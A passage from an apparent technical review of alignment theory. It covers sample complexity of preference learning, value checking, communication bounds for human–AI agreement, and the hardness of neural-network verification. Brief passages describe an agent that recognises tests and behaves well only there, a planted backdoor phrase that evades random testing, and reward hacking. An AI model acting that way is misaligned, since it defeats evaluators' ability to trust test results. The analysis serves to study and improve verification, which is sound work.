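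Gaikwad describes such cases with three quantities: α is the fraction of contexts with unreliable feedback (here 0.01), ε is how far the raters' choices are from a coin toss (here 0.1), and γ is the value lost by acting as if the wrong world were real. The *value gap* is how much worse the learner does, on average, than someone who knows which world is real.

The preprint went through three versions in September 2025. In the abstract of the third, dated 15 September, Gaikwad claims that any learner needs "exponentially many samples", and gives the number as exp(nαε²). But n is itself the number of samples, so the formula cannot say how many are necessary. The theorem in the paper is different:

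value gap after n questions ≥ (γ/4)·exp(−n·α·κ(ε)),

where κ(ε) is about 8ε² when ε is small. The minus sign matters. What changes exponentially is the guaranteed value gap, and it *shrinks* as the learner asks more questions.

The proof measures how much evidence each answer provides. An answer about doses provides at most κ(ε) on average, and all other answers provide none. Only a fraction α of questions are about doses, so n questions provide at most n·α·κ(ε). By a standard inequality, the learner picks the wrong world with probability at least a quarter of exp(−evidence), and each such mistake causes a loss of at least γ.

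Solving for n gives the minimum number of questions. Gaikwad also proves that a certain number is enough if a "calibration oracle" tells the learner which contexts have unreliable feedback. If the acceptable value gap is 1% of γ, the figures are as follows:

| α | ε | Minimum without the oracle | Enough with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 4,000 | 23,000 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 400,000 | 2.3 million |
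| 0.1% | 0.01 | 4 million | 23 million |

These numbers can be large, but they do not grow exponentially in any parameter. They also agree with the usual count for telling two biased coins apart. It takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that lands heads 40% of the time. If only a fraction α of questions produce a toss, the learner needs about 1/(αε²) questions. For the first row this gives 10,000, which is between the two figures in the table.

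The oracle therefore has no exponential barrier to remove. The learner in the theorem hardly needs it, because anyone who knows what the two worlds are also knows where they differ, and can ignore answers about other contexts. The oracle does save the raters' time. In the first row, it lets the learner skim 23,000 contexts and ask raters about only the 230 or so that it flags. A detector that flags 90% of the unreliable contexts and 5% of the others would also help. About 15% of the contexts it flags would be unreliable, so the learner would need about 1,500 ratings.

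The problem is harder when the learner does not know where the feedback is unreliable. If the learner has a list of candidate regions, the number of questions grows roughly with the logarithm of the list's length, so a million candidates might require several times as many questions as one. An exponential barrier appears if the region can be any set of contexts. Contexts described by 30 bits have 2^(2^30) subsets, and the logarithm of that number is about a billion. The relevant parameter is therefore the complexity of the region. Raters' errors are probably much more regular than an arbitrary set. For example, raters may consistently favour long or flattering answers.

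Regular errors can cause a worse problem, which the theorem does not cover. Suppose that in one world people value confident answers, and in another they value accurate answers but cannot spot confident mistakes. Raters would give identical feedback in both worlds, so no number of ratings could tell the worlds apart, however simple the error. The learner would need another kind of evidence, such as ratings from experts who have checked the facts. The theorem does not cover this case because Gaikwad's model assumes that the two worlds always produce different feedback, which means enough questions will separate them.

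Gaikwad suggests several ways to build a detector, one of which is to train two preference models on different views of the data and flag contexts where they disagree. This could find errors that affect only one of the models, but it would probably miss an error that all the raters share, because both models would learn it.

Gaikwad also describes how to estimate the three quantities. Auditors would check a sample of contexts to estimate α, and compare the raters' choices with carefully adjudicated ones to estimate ε. These are plans for future work, and the preprint's listing invites collaborators for large-scale experiments. Without these estimates, we can't tell which row of the table, if any, resembles real preference data.

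### Learning to pick a good response

Even accurate feedback can be insufficient if what a person says about one prompt reveals nothing about the next. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) makes this precise for *inference-time alignment*, in which developers leave a model as it is and select among its responses. The paper is about when a learner can discover from feedback alone how to select well.

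Each response to a prompt is either good or bad. For every prompt, the model gives a good response with at least some fixed probability. The learner sees m training prompts, each with k responses labeled good or bad. It then gets a new prompt with k responses and must pick a good one. If the probability of a good response is at least 30%, ten responses are enough to include a good one for at least 95% of prompts.

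The learner also knows a *reward class*, a set of reward functions that includes the true one. A reward function r assigns 1 to good responses and 0 to bad ones. The **alignment dimension** of the class is the largest d for which there are d prompts x_i, each with a pair of responses y_i⁰ and y_i¹, such that every way of choosing one response from each pair matches some reward function in the class. Formally, for every string b of d bits, the class must contain an r with

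r(x_i, y_i^(b_i)) = 1 and r(x_i, y_i^(1−b_i)) = 0 for every i.

The same prompt may appear more than once, with different responses. With d = 3, the class must contain reward functions for all eight combinations of winners. Knowing the winners of two pairs then doesn't help determine the winner of the third. If such pairs exist for every d, the dimension is infinite.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when the alignment dimension is finite. "Possible" means that, for any desired accuracy, some finite k and m are enough for every distribution of prompts and every true function in the class.

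The hard instance consists of d such pairs, with the winner of each decided by a coin toss. The training data contain mk responses, which reveal the winners of at most mk pairs. If d is at least 4mk², then with probability at least 3/4 every response in the new test comes from a pair the learner has never seen. Its choice is then no better than a coin toss, so it picks a bad response at least 3/8 of the time on average. With 10,000 training prompts and ten responses to each, this argument needs four million unrelated pairs. If the dimension is infinite, there are always enough pairs for the argument to apply, however much data the learner has.

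When the dimension is finite, the learner can succeed by running a tournament. It first learns to tell a good response from a bad one when shown both side by side. It then compares every pair of candidates and picks the one with the most wins. If there are B bad candidates and the comparisons are correct, every good candidate beats all of them and has at least B wins, while a bad one has at most B − 1. To reach an error rate of ε, this method needs roughly k²·d/ε training prompts, ignoring constants and logarithms.

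This is far above the lower bound. For ten candidates and a 10% error rate, it is about 400,000 times larger, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Hanneke and colleagues leave open how many questions are actually needed.

Picking a good response can be much easier than learning which responses are good. In one example, each prompt has two possible responses, such as a clarifying question and an immediate answer. The clarifying question is always good, while the quality of the immediate answer varies from prompt to prompt without any pattern. The learner can't work out when the immediate answer is good from any finite amount of data. But it can pick the clarifying question whenever that is among the candidates. Otherwise it can pick the immediate answer, because at least one candidate is almost certainly good. The alignment dimension is zero, and the learner needs no training data.

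A common training method can fail on this easy problem. If developers fit a reward function to the training data, the function may wrongly score the immediate answer as good for every unseen prompt. Using that function to select responses can then produce a bad answer every time.

The theorem about infinite dimension can't apply to a reward model of fixed size. A model stored in b bits can represent at most 2^b reward functions, and a class of dimension d must contain at least 2^d, so d is at most b. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, the dimension is at most 16 billion. The bound on training prompts could then be as high as 10^13, which is too large to be a useful guide.

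A more informative quantity would be the dimension of the judgments that people might plausibly make. The hard instance requires a person with millions of unrelated preferences, much like the person with 300 independent goals in Blokpoel's reduction. Hanneke and colleagues do not estimate the dimension for any real data. They also assume perfect good-or-bad labels and leave open the case where people say which of two responses is better, which is what developers usually ask them.

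### Checking values without learning them

Someone testing an existing agent may only need to know whether its values match a person's. Checking this can take fewer questions than learning the person's values from scratch. For example, confirming a guessed ranking of ten options takes nine comparisons, while working out the ranking without a guess takes 22. Brown and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, two queries are enough to check an agent's values, however many situations it might face.

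The tester knows exactly how much the person values each situation, or *state*, and can build any test environment. The agent is rational, meaning it always takes the best action according to its own reward function. Each query reveals the agent's whole *policy*, which gives its action in every state.

The tester rescales the person's values so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every other state, the agent can either stay there or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise.

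If a state is worth 0.70 to the person and the tolerance is 0.01, an agent with the right values stays in the first environment, where p is 0.69, and gambles in the second, where p is 0.71. An agent that makes both choices must value the state at between 0.69 and 0.71. The tester sets p separately for each state, so two environments are enough to test every state. Brown and colleagues also prove that an agent that passes will behave nearly optimally in any other environment with the same states and values.

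They compare this with a result by Amin and Singh, who showed how to *learn* an agent's reward function with a number of policy queries proportional to log|S| + log(1/ε), where |S| is the number of states and ε is now the precision. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, the base-2 logarithms are about 10 and 7, so learning takes about 17 queries, ignoring constants, compared with two for checking.

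Both numbers are small because each query reveals many choices at once. A policy for 1,000 states contains 998 choices between staying and gambling, so the two-query test examines 1,996 choices. If the tester had to ask about one state at a time, the number of questions would grow in proportion to the number of states.

The count of two queries also leaves out the questions needed to learn what the person wants. Brown and colleagues studied this in a driving simulator, where a program first asks which of two drives is better and then turns the answers into a short test for other agents. When a simulated person answered according to a fixed reward function, the best tests classified agents with 100% accuracy, and one used six of the 100 original questions. In a small pilot with real human answers, accuracy was 72%. The pilot cannot show why accuracy was lower, but real people do not necessarily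 follow a fixed weighted sum of the program's features. Once someone has answered the questions, the tester can reuse the test on many agents.

The rationality assumption matters even more, because it lets the tester infer how the agent will act elsewhere from how it acts in the test. It rules out an agent that recognises the test and behaves well only there. Brown and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment if the tester can only watch the actions the agent happens to take.

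The hard instance is an agent that acts partly at random. If it takes a bad action 1% of the time in some state, it has a 37% chance of behaving well in 100 consecutive observations there. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes 299 observations, and rarer bad actions take proportionally more. If the agent's behaviour in one state does not help predict its behaviour in another, the tester has to repeat these observations in every state.

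## How much communication agreement between humans and AI systems needs

The query bounds above are on the number of questions put to one person who holds all the missing information. When a person and an AI system each know something the other doesn't, both have to send information, and theorists count the messages or bits they exchange.

Research on this question starts from a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people have a *common prior*, meaning they assigned the same probabilities to everything before seeing any evidence. They then see different evidence and update by Bayes' rule. If their current estimates of some quantity are common knowledge (each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the estimates must be equal. Aumann did not address how long two people would have to talk to reach that point.

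### Talking until the estimates match

For example, suppose a machine has a fault with nine equally likely causes, numbered 1 to 9, and only causes 3 and 4 are dangerous. An engineer runs a test that shows whether the cause is among 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. An AI system runs a different test, which shows whether the cause is among 1–4, among 5–8 or is 9. Each knows how the other's test works, but not its result. The true cause is 1, so the engineer puts the probability of danger at 1/3 and the AI system puts it at 1/2.

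The engineer announces 1/3, which rules out causes 7–9. The AI system announces 1/2, so the engineer learns that the cause is among 1–4. The engineer then announces 1/3 again. If the engineer's test had pointed to 4–6, the engineer would now know that the cause was 4 and would have announced 1. The AI system therefore rules out cause 4 and also arrives at 1/3.

In 2005 Scott Aaronson proved that such conversations are short. If the quantity lies between 0 and 1, and the two parties want their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, then on the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is on the order of 2,000 messages, whether the world has nine possible states or 2^50.

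The number of states drops out because of a simple identity. Let a be the estimate that one party has just announced and b the other party's next estimate. The second party knows a as well as its own evidence, so averaging over all states gives

E[b²] = E[a²] + E[(b − a)²].

As long as the estimates differ by more than ε in more than a fraction δ of cases, each message raises the average squared estimate by at least δε². That average cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

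The guarantee is average-case because it allows failure in a fraction δ of cases. In *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, Aaronson points out that when each party holds n bits of evidence, taking turns announcing estimates requires on the order of n steps for some pairs of inputs. Sending all the evidence takes at most n bits in each direction.

Agreement is also a weaker goal than finding the truth. Suppose an action is safe only if two on/off switches are in the same position, and each party sees a different switch. If all four combinations are equally likely, both parties put the probability of safety at 50%, so they agree without communicating. If each sent one bit giving the position of its switch, both would know whether the action is safe.

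### Several objectives and no common prior

Aaronson's bound assumes a common prior, which a person and a trained network are unlikely to have. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, by Aran Nayebi, drops this assumption and extends the problem to many agents and many objectives, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy. The agents are human raters and AI systems, and their messages are judgments such as ratings, comparisons and safety flags.

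Five quantities describe an instance, apart from δ:

- **M** is the number of objectives. Each is a function that gives every state a value between 0 and 1.
- **N** is the number of agents.
- **D** is the number of possible states for an objective. A state might be a prompt together with everything the system did in response.
- **ε** is the largest acceptable gap between any two agents' estimates of an objective.
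- **ν** is the distance between two agents' priors. When each agent has a single prior, it is the sum over all states of the difference between the two probabilities. If one agent thinks that a deployment will go wrong with probability 1% and another thinks 5%, then ν = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

The agents succeed if, for every objective, every pair of them ends up within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. They share the same objective functions and disagree only about which state they are in. The model can therefore represent a difference in values only if the state includes facts about what people want.

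### The bound that holds for every protocol

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M·N²·log(1/ε) bits.

The proof in the first version of Nayebi (2025), posted that February, gives every agent a private number drawn uniformly at random and takes the sum of these numbers as the objective. With two agents holding x and y, the objective can be rescaled to (x + y)/2. The second agent learns about x only through the conversation, so the conversation must narrow x down to a range about as wide as ε. That requires on the order of 1/ε possible conversations, or about log₂(1/ε) bits. The proof counts these bits once for every pair of agents and once for every objective.

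The formula gives a small number of bits for modest inputs. With ten objectives, two agents and ε = 0.01, it gives about 270 bits, ignoring constants, or about 34 characters of plain text.

Because the numbers are drawn at random, a typical state in this example is as hard as any other. The agents also share a prior, so differing priors don't explain how much they must communicate. The bound is therefore average-case over states, like Aaronson's guarantee, and worst-case only over objectives and priors, because Nayebi can choose ones that make agreement require a lot of communication.

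The bound is exponential only if M or N is exponential. Nayebi gives the example of one objective per state, which makes M grow in proportion to D, and derives from it a "No-Free-Lunch" principle that encoding all human values is intractable. But multiplying by M is justified only if the objectives are unrelated. If ten objectives are all smooth functions of the same x and y, the agents can settle all ten by exchanging those two numbers once, with a little extra precision. Similarly, agreeing on a million human values that derive from a few dozen underlying concerns would take far less communication than agreeing on a million unrelated ones.

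The factor N² also looks too large for this example. The following calculation is not Nayebi's. Suppose 100 agents want to agree on the average of their numbers to within 0.001. The formula gives about 100,000 bits. But the first agent can round its number to three decimal places and pass it on, and each of the others can add its own rounded number to the running total. The total has 100,001 possible values, so it fits in 17 bits. Collecting the total takes 99 messages and sending it back takes another 99, which is about 3,400 bits. In general, this method needs about N·log(N/ε) bits, because a single message can serve many pairs of agents.

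With enough agents, the example requires no communication. Before anyone speaks, each agent expects the others' numbers to average one half, so any two agents' estimates of the overall average differ by at most 1/N. A thousand agents therefore agree to within 0.001 without exchanging a bit. The proposition could still be true, since it only requires that some hard example exist, and one that agents cannot summarise with a running total might require the N² factor. For one human and one AI system that factor is only 4, so whether it is needed matters mainly for large groups.

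### Where the number of states comes in

Nayebi also gives an algorithm, in which the agents announce their estimates until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior and then continue as in Aaronson's method. It needs at most on the order of

M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

The first term comes from a counting argument. Until the agents are done, at least one of them learns something new in every round of about N messages, meaning it can distinguish states it couldn't before. With D states, this can happen to each agent at most D − 1 times, so N agents need fewer than N·D rounds. The second term comes from Aaronson's bound for N agents, with the failure probability for each pair of agents and each objective made small enough that these probabilities add up to at most δ.

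With ten objectives, two agents and 2^50 states, the first term is about 4.5 × 10^16 messages. Sending them at a million per second would take more than 1,400 years. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 5 × 10^11.

The gap between 270 bits and 4.5 × 10^16 messages is therefore due to D. But an upper bound on one algorithm does not rule out a better one. An agent can name one of 2^50 possibilities in 50 bits, so for ten objectives, two agents could tell each other everything they know in 1,000 bits. If their combined evidence identifies the state, they will agree exactly, whatever their priors were.

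Agents with different priors may never agree if their combined evidence does not identify the state. Suppose one agent's prior probability for an event is 90%, another's is 50%, and neither has any evidence. With no evidence to share, honest Bayesians would stay at 90% and 50% forever. Any guarantee of agreement without a common prior therefore requires the agents to have enough evidence between them.

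Nayebi gives two further lower bounds for restricted types of conversation. One covers "smooth" protocols, in which the agents' final beliefs are closer together than their priors by a set margin. This bound replaces log(1/ε) with ν + log(1/ε). Since ν is at most 1 in this theorem, the change adds at most 40 bits to the 270.

The other bound is much larger:

M·N²·[D·ν + log(1/ε)] bits.

With 2^50 states and ν = 1, this is again about 4.5 × 10^16. It applies to agents who first construct a common prior, by satisfying a set of equations due to Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet, and only then discuss the objective. Each bit they send may change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor. The theorem also assumes that exactly one chain of states connects any two states, where at least one agent cannot tell each state in the chain from the next.

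The simplest such arrangement puts the states in a row. A person's evidence narrows the state down to {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on, and the AI system's evidence narrows it down to {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on. Each party numbers its groups in order and sends one bit saying whether its group's number is odd or even. If the true state is 3, the person's evidence leaves 3 or 4, and the AI system's leaves 2 or 3. Both are in their second group, so both send "even". The person's message rules out state 2, which is in the person's first group, and the AI system's message rules out state 4, which is in the AI system's third group. Both parties now have only state 3 left, so they agree exactly after two bits, regardless of the number of states.

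Nayebi's conditions limit the factor by which a message can change the relative likelihood of two states, so they exclude this conversation, in which a plain statement rules some states out completely. Nayebi defends the limit by arguing that realistic agents update gradually. But the limit alone does not make D matter. Suppose each party sends its bit 20 times through a noisy channel that transmits it correctly 75% of the time. Each transmission changes the odds by a factor of three. With 15 correct transmissions and five errors, which is typical, the odds in favour of the right answer are 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1. Unless the priors are extremely lopsided, 40 bits are then enough for close agreement with high probability.

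The lower bound depends on D because the agents must build a common prior over all the states before they discuss the objective. The theorem gives a good reason not to design a conversation that way, but it does not show that people and AI systems need as much communication if they skip this step.

### Agents with limited computing power

So far the agents have had unlimited computing power. Nayebi also considers agents who can only evaluate an objective in a given state and draw random samples from another agent's beliefs, with no explicit list of probabilities.

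Such an agent needs a lot of computation to interpret a message. It has to estimate what the other agent would have said in each state, which depends on how that agent interpreted the previous message, and so on back to the start. Nayebi's protocol makes these estimates with a tree of samples. Each message adds a level to the tree, and each level multiplies the number of samples by at least 40/ε. With ε = 0.01, five levels require about 10^18 samples. Since the conversation may contain about N²·D messages, the running time is exponential in D. If D is exponential in the size of the input, the running time is doubly exponential.

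The paper works out one case with two agents, a common prior, a single objective and very loose tolerances of ε = δ = 1/2. It also requires the conversation to resemble one between perfect Bayesians, but only loosely, since the two conversations' probabilities of passing any yes/no test an observer might apply can differ by up to 1/2. The estimated number of operations has about 19 trillion digits.

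This figure is an upper bound for one protocol, and it would be the same if the world had only two states. Agents with an explicit list of D states and everyone's probabilities could update the list after each message in roughly N·D steps, which is trivial for a thousand states. The enormous number therefore reflects the computation needed to imitate Bayesian reasoning by sampling, even loosely, and agreement on one objective could be much easier.

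Nayebi also proves a lower bound for sampling, using a rare event. Two agents have almost identical priors but disagree about a single "needle" state whose probability is about ν. Any protocol of this type needs on the order of 1/ν samples before the conversation starts. If ν is about e^(−D), where D is the number of states, this is about e^D samples, or about 5 × 10^21 for 50 states.

The needle is too rare to affect agreement as Nayebi defines it. Objectives lie between 0 and 1, so ignoring a state with probability e^(−D) changes an objective's average by at most e^(−D), far less than any realistic ε. The definition also allows agents to disagree in a share δ of cases, and they learn something that makes the needle likely in far fewer cases than that. Agents with a disagreement this small can therefore meet the criterion without finding the needle, so the bound measures the communication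 needed to detect a difference between priors that may not affect the outcome.

However, a good average doesn't rule out rare disasters, and an auditor may well care about a one-in-a-million event. Finding an example by random sampling, with 95% confidence, takes about three million samples. An automated evaluator can check that many, but a human rater who spent ten seconds on each would need almost a year without a break. The number of samples is large, but it grows exponentially in D only if the event's probability shrinks exponentially in D.

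Nayebi concludes from the sampling bound and the D·ν bound that *reward hacking* is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. Reward hacking means that a system finds ways to score well that its designers did not intend. The sampling bound supports part of this conclusion, because a finite sample will miss some rare states. For reward hacking to follow, the reward must also be wrong in some of those states, and training must lead the system to them. Both conditions are plausible for a powerful optimiser, but the theorem includes neither because it does not model an optimiser.

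### Replacing Bayesian rationality with calibration

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth, 2025) avoids the heavy computation by replacing full Bayesian rationality with weaker conditions on the agents, based on *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Anyone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can check this without knowing the forecaster's prior or listing the possible states.

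According to Nayebi's comparison of frameworks, their protocols work without a common prior and for agents with limited computing power, and have explicit upper bounds, but they do not cover several objectives at once or noisy messages, and have no matching lower bounds. Nayebi argues that his framework can incorporate such protocols and extend them to many objectives.

Their existence weakens one of Nayebi's main arguments. He treats perfectly rational agents with ideal communication as the best case, so anything hard for them can only be harder for real people and real AI systems. This holds for a bound that applies to every way of communicating, such as the 270 bits, but not for the exponential running times, because much of that time comes from imitating a perfect Bayesian, which calibrated agents don't have to do. Real agents may be worse reasoners than Nayebi's, but they may also face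 easier objectives and priors than the ones he constructed.

Calibration does not ensure that forecasts are informative. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, is perfectly calibrated. Two such forecasters would always agree, but their forecasts would not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

### The sizes of M, D and ν in practice

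Despite the theorems, Nayebi's paper describes alignment as tractable in principle if developers limit the number of objectives and exploit the structure of each task. In a June 2026 talk also called *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, he recommended small sets of values suited to one setting, such as a coding assistant, or a few values that almost everyone accepts, such as keeping AI systems open to human correction. To deal with D, he recommended focusing on the safety-critical parts of the state space and stress-testing them with extended interactions.

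This advice amounts to choosing parameters and keeping them small, so its value depends on how large they are in practice. Nayebi gives examples of M and D but no measurements.

Machines could manage even a large **M**. A million unrelated objectives, two agents and ε = 0.01 give about 27 million bits, or 3.3 megabytes. But a person supplying half of those bits through yes/no answers, at ten seconds each, would need more than four years.

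**D** depends heavily on how finely the world is described. Nayebi said in the talk that D is usually exponentially large in practice. If a state is a prompt of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 states. But if the objectives and the agents' evidence concern only ten yes/no features of the prompt, the agents can treat all prompts with the same features as one state. That leaves 1,024 states, and the M·N²·D term for ten objectives and two agents falls to about 41,000 messages. However, it is hard to know in advance which ten features matter, and the count would leave out any feature that everyone has overlooked.

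**ν** has a similar problem, because describing a situation in finer detail can make ν large even when two agents nearly agree. Suppose a situation has 1,000 independent yes/no details, and one agent gives each detail a 50% probability of being "yes" while the other gives each 55%. The distance between their priors over complete descriptions of the situation is about 1.77, close to the maximum of 2, because small differences in 1,000 details add up. Yet if the objective is the share of details that turn out to be "yes", their estimates are 0.50 and 0.55, so they already agree to within ε = 0.1.

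## Verifying that a trained network meets a specification

A specification for a neural network usually consists of a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The network meets the specification if every input in the region produces an output that satisfies the condition.

Most of the theorems concern networks of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Each neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then applies ReLU(t) = max(t, 0) to the result. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive output, the whole network is a linear function, which makes ReLU networks simpler to analyse than most.

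A common specification is *local robustness*, which requires the network to keep the same label for a correctly labelled image when any or all of its pixels change by up to some small amount. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, point out that checking this has the form the hardness theorems describe, because the permitted images form a box and the wrong labels form a region of outputs.

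### Turning a formula into a network

In the 2017 paper that introduced the Reluplex verifier, Katz and co-workers proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof translates logical formulas into networks. A simplified version of the translation needs only one layer of ReLUs.

Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false, and "not b" becomes 1 − b. For the clause "a or not b", the network computes

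1 − ReLU(b − a).

This is 0 when a = 0 and b = 1, the only setting that makes the clause false, and 1 otherwise. For any clause, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's literals.

Fractional inputs can make the network count every clause as true even when the formula has no solution. If every variable is ½, any clause with at least two literals has a sum of at least 1, so the network counts it as true. To rule out fractional inputs, an extra neuron for each variable x computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The verifier then has to decide whether some input makes every clause value 1 and every new value 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

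A random formula with 1,000 variables and 4,270 clauses, near the ratio where such formulas are hardest, becomes a network of 5,270 neurons. A network can therefore be small by modern standards and still be hard to verify. However, this network's weights were copied from the formula, not learned through training.

### Transformers and unrestricted programs

In a transformer, each position in a text draws on other positions through *attention*. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study an idealised version in which each position attends to exactly one other. Verifying these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them always behave identically. EXPSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory, is provably larger than P, so the hardness here doesn't depend on the assumption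 that P ≠ NP.

The EXPSPACE result depends on allowing texts of any length, but deployed models have a maximum input length. If the limit is L tokens (word fragments), any harmful input has at most L tokens, and running the model on it once exposes the harm. For limits that a model could process in practice, this puts the question back in NP. The question is still hard in the worst case, but the step from NP to EXPSPACE comes from inputs too long for any real model to process. Bergsträßer and colleagues challenge researchers to apply automated verification to transformers in practice, despite the worst-case hardness.

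No general method can verify that systems able to run arbitrary programs meet a specification. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to alignment and extends it to systems that rewrite themselves. Even with a certificate that the current version has the safety property, no algorithm can decide whether the next modification will preserve it.

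*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment: Machines that Halt* (2024) observes that a feedforward network always halts because it performs a fixed amount of computation. Its alignment is therefore decidable, though still intractable. The paper suggests a less computationally demanding alternative: run a "judge" function on each output and block the ones it rejects. This checks one output at a time instead of verifying the network on all inputs, but the difficulty then lies in writing the judge function.

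Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting systems to finite, halting ones makes verification decidable only for a single fixed system, not for whatever it becomes after modifying itself. This objection is strong against certifying a self-modifying system once and never checking it again, but weaker if developers verify each new version or accept only changes that come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita also discusses proof requirements, and argues that every such strategy gives up some generality, speed or exactness.

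### The argument against general guarantees

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, that it is not solvable where people can define it, and that solving it would not make society safe. The complexity results above support the second claim. Großmann adds that monitors can miss harmful behaviour, that training optimises imperfect substitutes for what people want, and that rare failures accumulate when a system runs millions of times. Großmann concludes that nobody can guarantee alignment in general across open-ended conditions.

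*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher and one of Großmann's main sources, argues that deciding whether a system satisfies "any non-trivial alignment property" over its full input domain is NP-hard for feedforward networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. For feedforward networks, this claim is too strong unless it excludes some simple properties. "The output for this one prompt is safe" is non-trivial, since it is true of some networks and false of others, but a single run can check it. Engineers can also make some properties true by construction. For example, if a network's last step caps every output at 1, verifying that the output never exceeds 1 requires no search.

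Großmann concedes that these worst-case results don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify, but considers worst-case analysis appropriate for general guarantees because such guarantees must hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones.

This defence combines two different worst cases. A guarantee for one system has to cover the worst *input* to that system, whereas the hardness theorems are about the worst *system*, since an instance of the problem is a whole network together with its specification. A company that wants a guarantee covering every input to its own model doesn't need a method that works for every possible model. Yao's argument that capable systems will seek out their own worst cases is also a reason to worry about inputs. The theorems rule out a fast universal verifier, the "general procedure" that Großmann says they limit, but they leave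 open whether a particular trained network is hard to verify.

### Accepting a small error rate

It may be enough to show that failures are very rare. Yao proves that verification is still hard when a small error rate is allowed, but only for tolerances below 2^-m, where m is the number of input variables. This range shrinks as systems become more complex. With 100 variables, it includes only tolerances below about 8 × 10^-31.

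Yao's second argument is an "inheritance theorem". Yao first argues that perfectly safe settings of a network's parameters are so rare that a random choice would never hit one. The theorem is meant to extend this conclusion to every positive tolerance. Its proof relies on the claim that all policies within a loose tolerance are also within a stricter one, but the reverse is true. Yao's own experiment also contradicts the conclusion, because 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%, and there should have been none if the theorem were correct.

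Random testing avoids the worst-case hardness of verification if the tester knows which distribution of inputs matters. If the true failure rate is at least ε, the probability that n independent tests all pass is at most (1 − ε)^n. This bound is about 5% when n ≈ 3/ε, so a tester who sees no failures in that many tests can be 95% confident that the rate is below ε.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | At 1,000 automatic checks per second | With a person taking 10 seconds per check |
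|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 0.3 seconds | 50 minutes |
| One in a million | 3 million | 50 minutes | almost a year |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 35 days | 950 years |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the network or how many inputs it has. If one test fails, the number of tests needed rises to about 4.7/ε, which is still not exponential. Yao describes a "death valley" between the error rates that people can verify, above 1%, and the rates that high-stakes uses require, below one in a million. If a program can recognise failures, random testing can verify an error rate of one in a million in under an hour.

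Deciding exactly whether a failure rate exceeds some limit is still hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a limit of one half by showing that deciding whether more than half of a certain set of inputs make a network output zero is complete for PP, a class that contains NP. The hard instances have proportions too close to one half for sampling to determine which side they are on. Few auditors need that precision, and a few thousand samples are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%.

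Testing a model on sampled inputs cannot certify that no harmful input exists, and the results apply only to the distribution the samples came from. Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase, which occurs in one ordinary prompt in a trillion. Three billion tests have about a 0.3% chance of including the phrase, but anyone who knows it can make the model fail every time. Someone may have planted the phrase deliberately as a backdoor. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues more generally that safety evidence must cover behaviour that adversarial users, changed conditions or the system itself could cause outside the evaluation.

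Even a low failure rate can produce many failures if a system makes enough decisions. Yao calculates that a system that makes 1,000 decisions per second and fails once per billion decisions would fail about every 11.6 days.

Yao also proves that for any finite set of tests, there is a policy that passes them all and fails on some other input. Yao fixes the tests first and then constructs a policy to pass them, which is a good reason not to rely on a published list of test questions. If the tester draws fresh tests after developers have fixed the policy, a policy that often fails will probably fail a test. The policy Yao constructs could still pass, because it fails on only one input.

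### Which parameters help

When a specification must hold for every input, sampling cannot replace verification, but some feature of real networks may make verification tractable. One candidate is the number of input variables, since a controller for an aircraft or a drone may read only five or six numbers. In a network with a single layer of ReLUs, each neuron divides the input space along a flat boundary. The network is linear within each resulting region, so a verifier can check the regions one at a time by linear programming. With 1,000 neurons, the maximum number of regions is 500,501 for two input variables and about 8 × 10^12 for five.

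The number of regions grows roughly like n^d for d inputs, which is polynomial for each fixed d but does not have the fixed-parameter form f(d)·poly(n). Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that verification is W[1]-hard in the input dimension, so the exponent probably has to grow with d.

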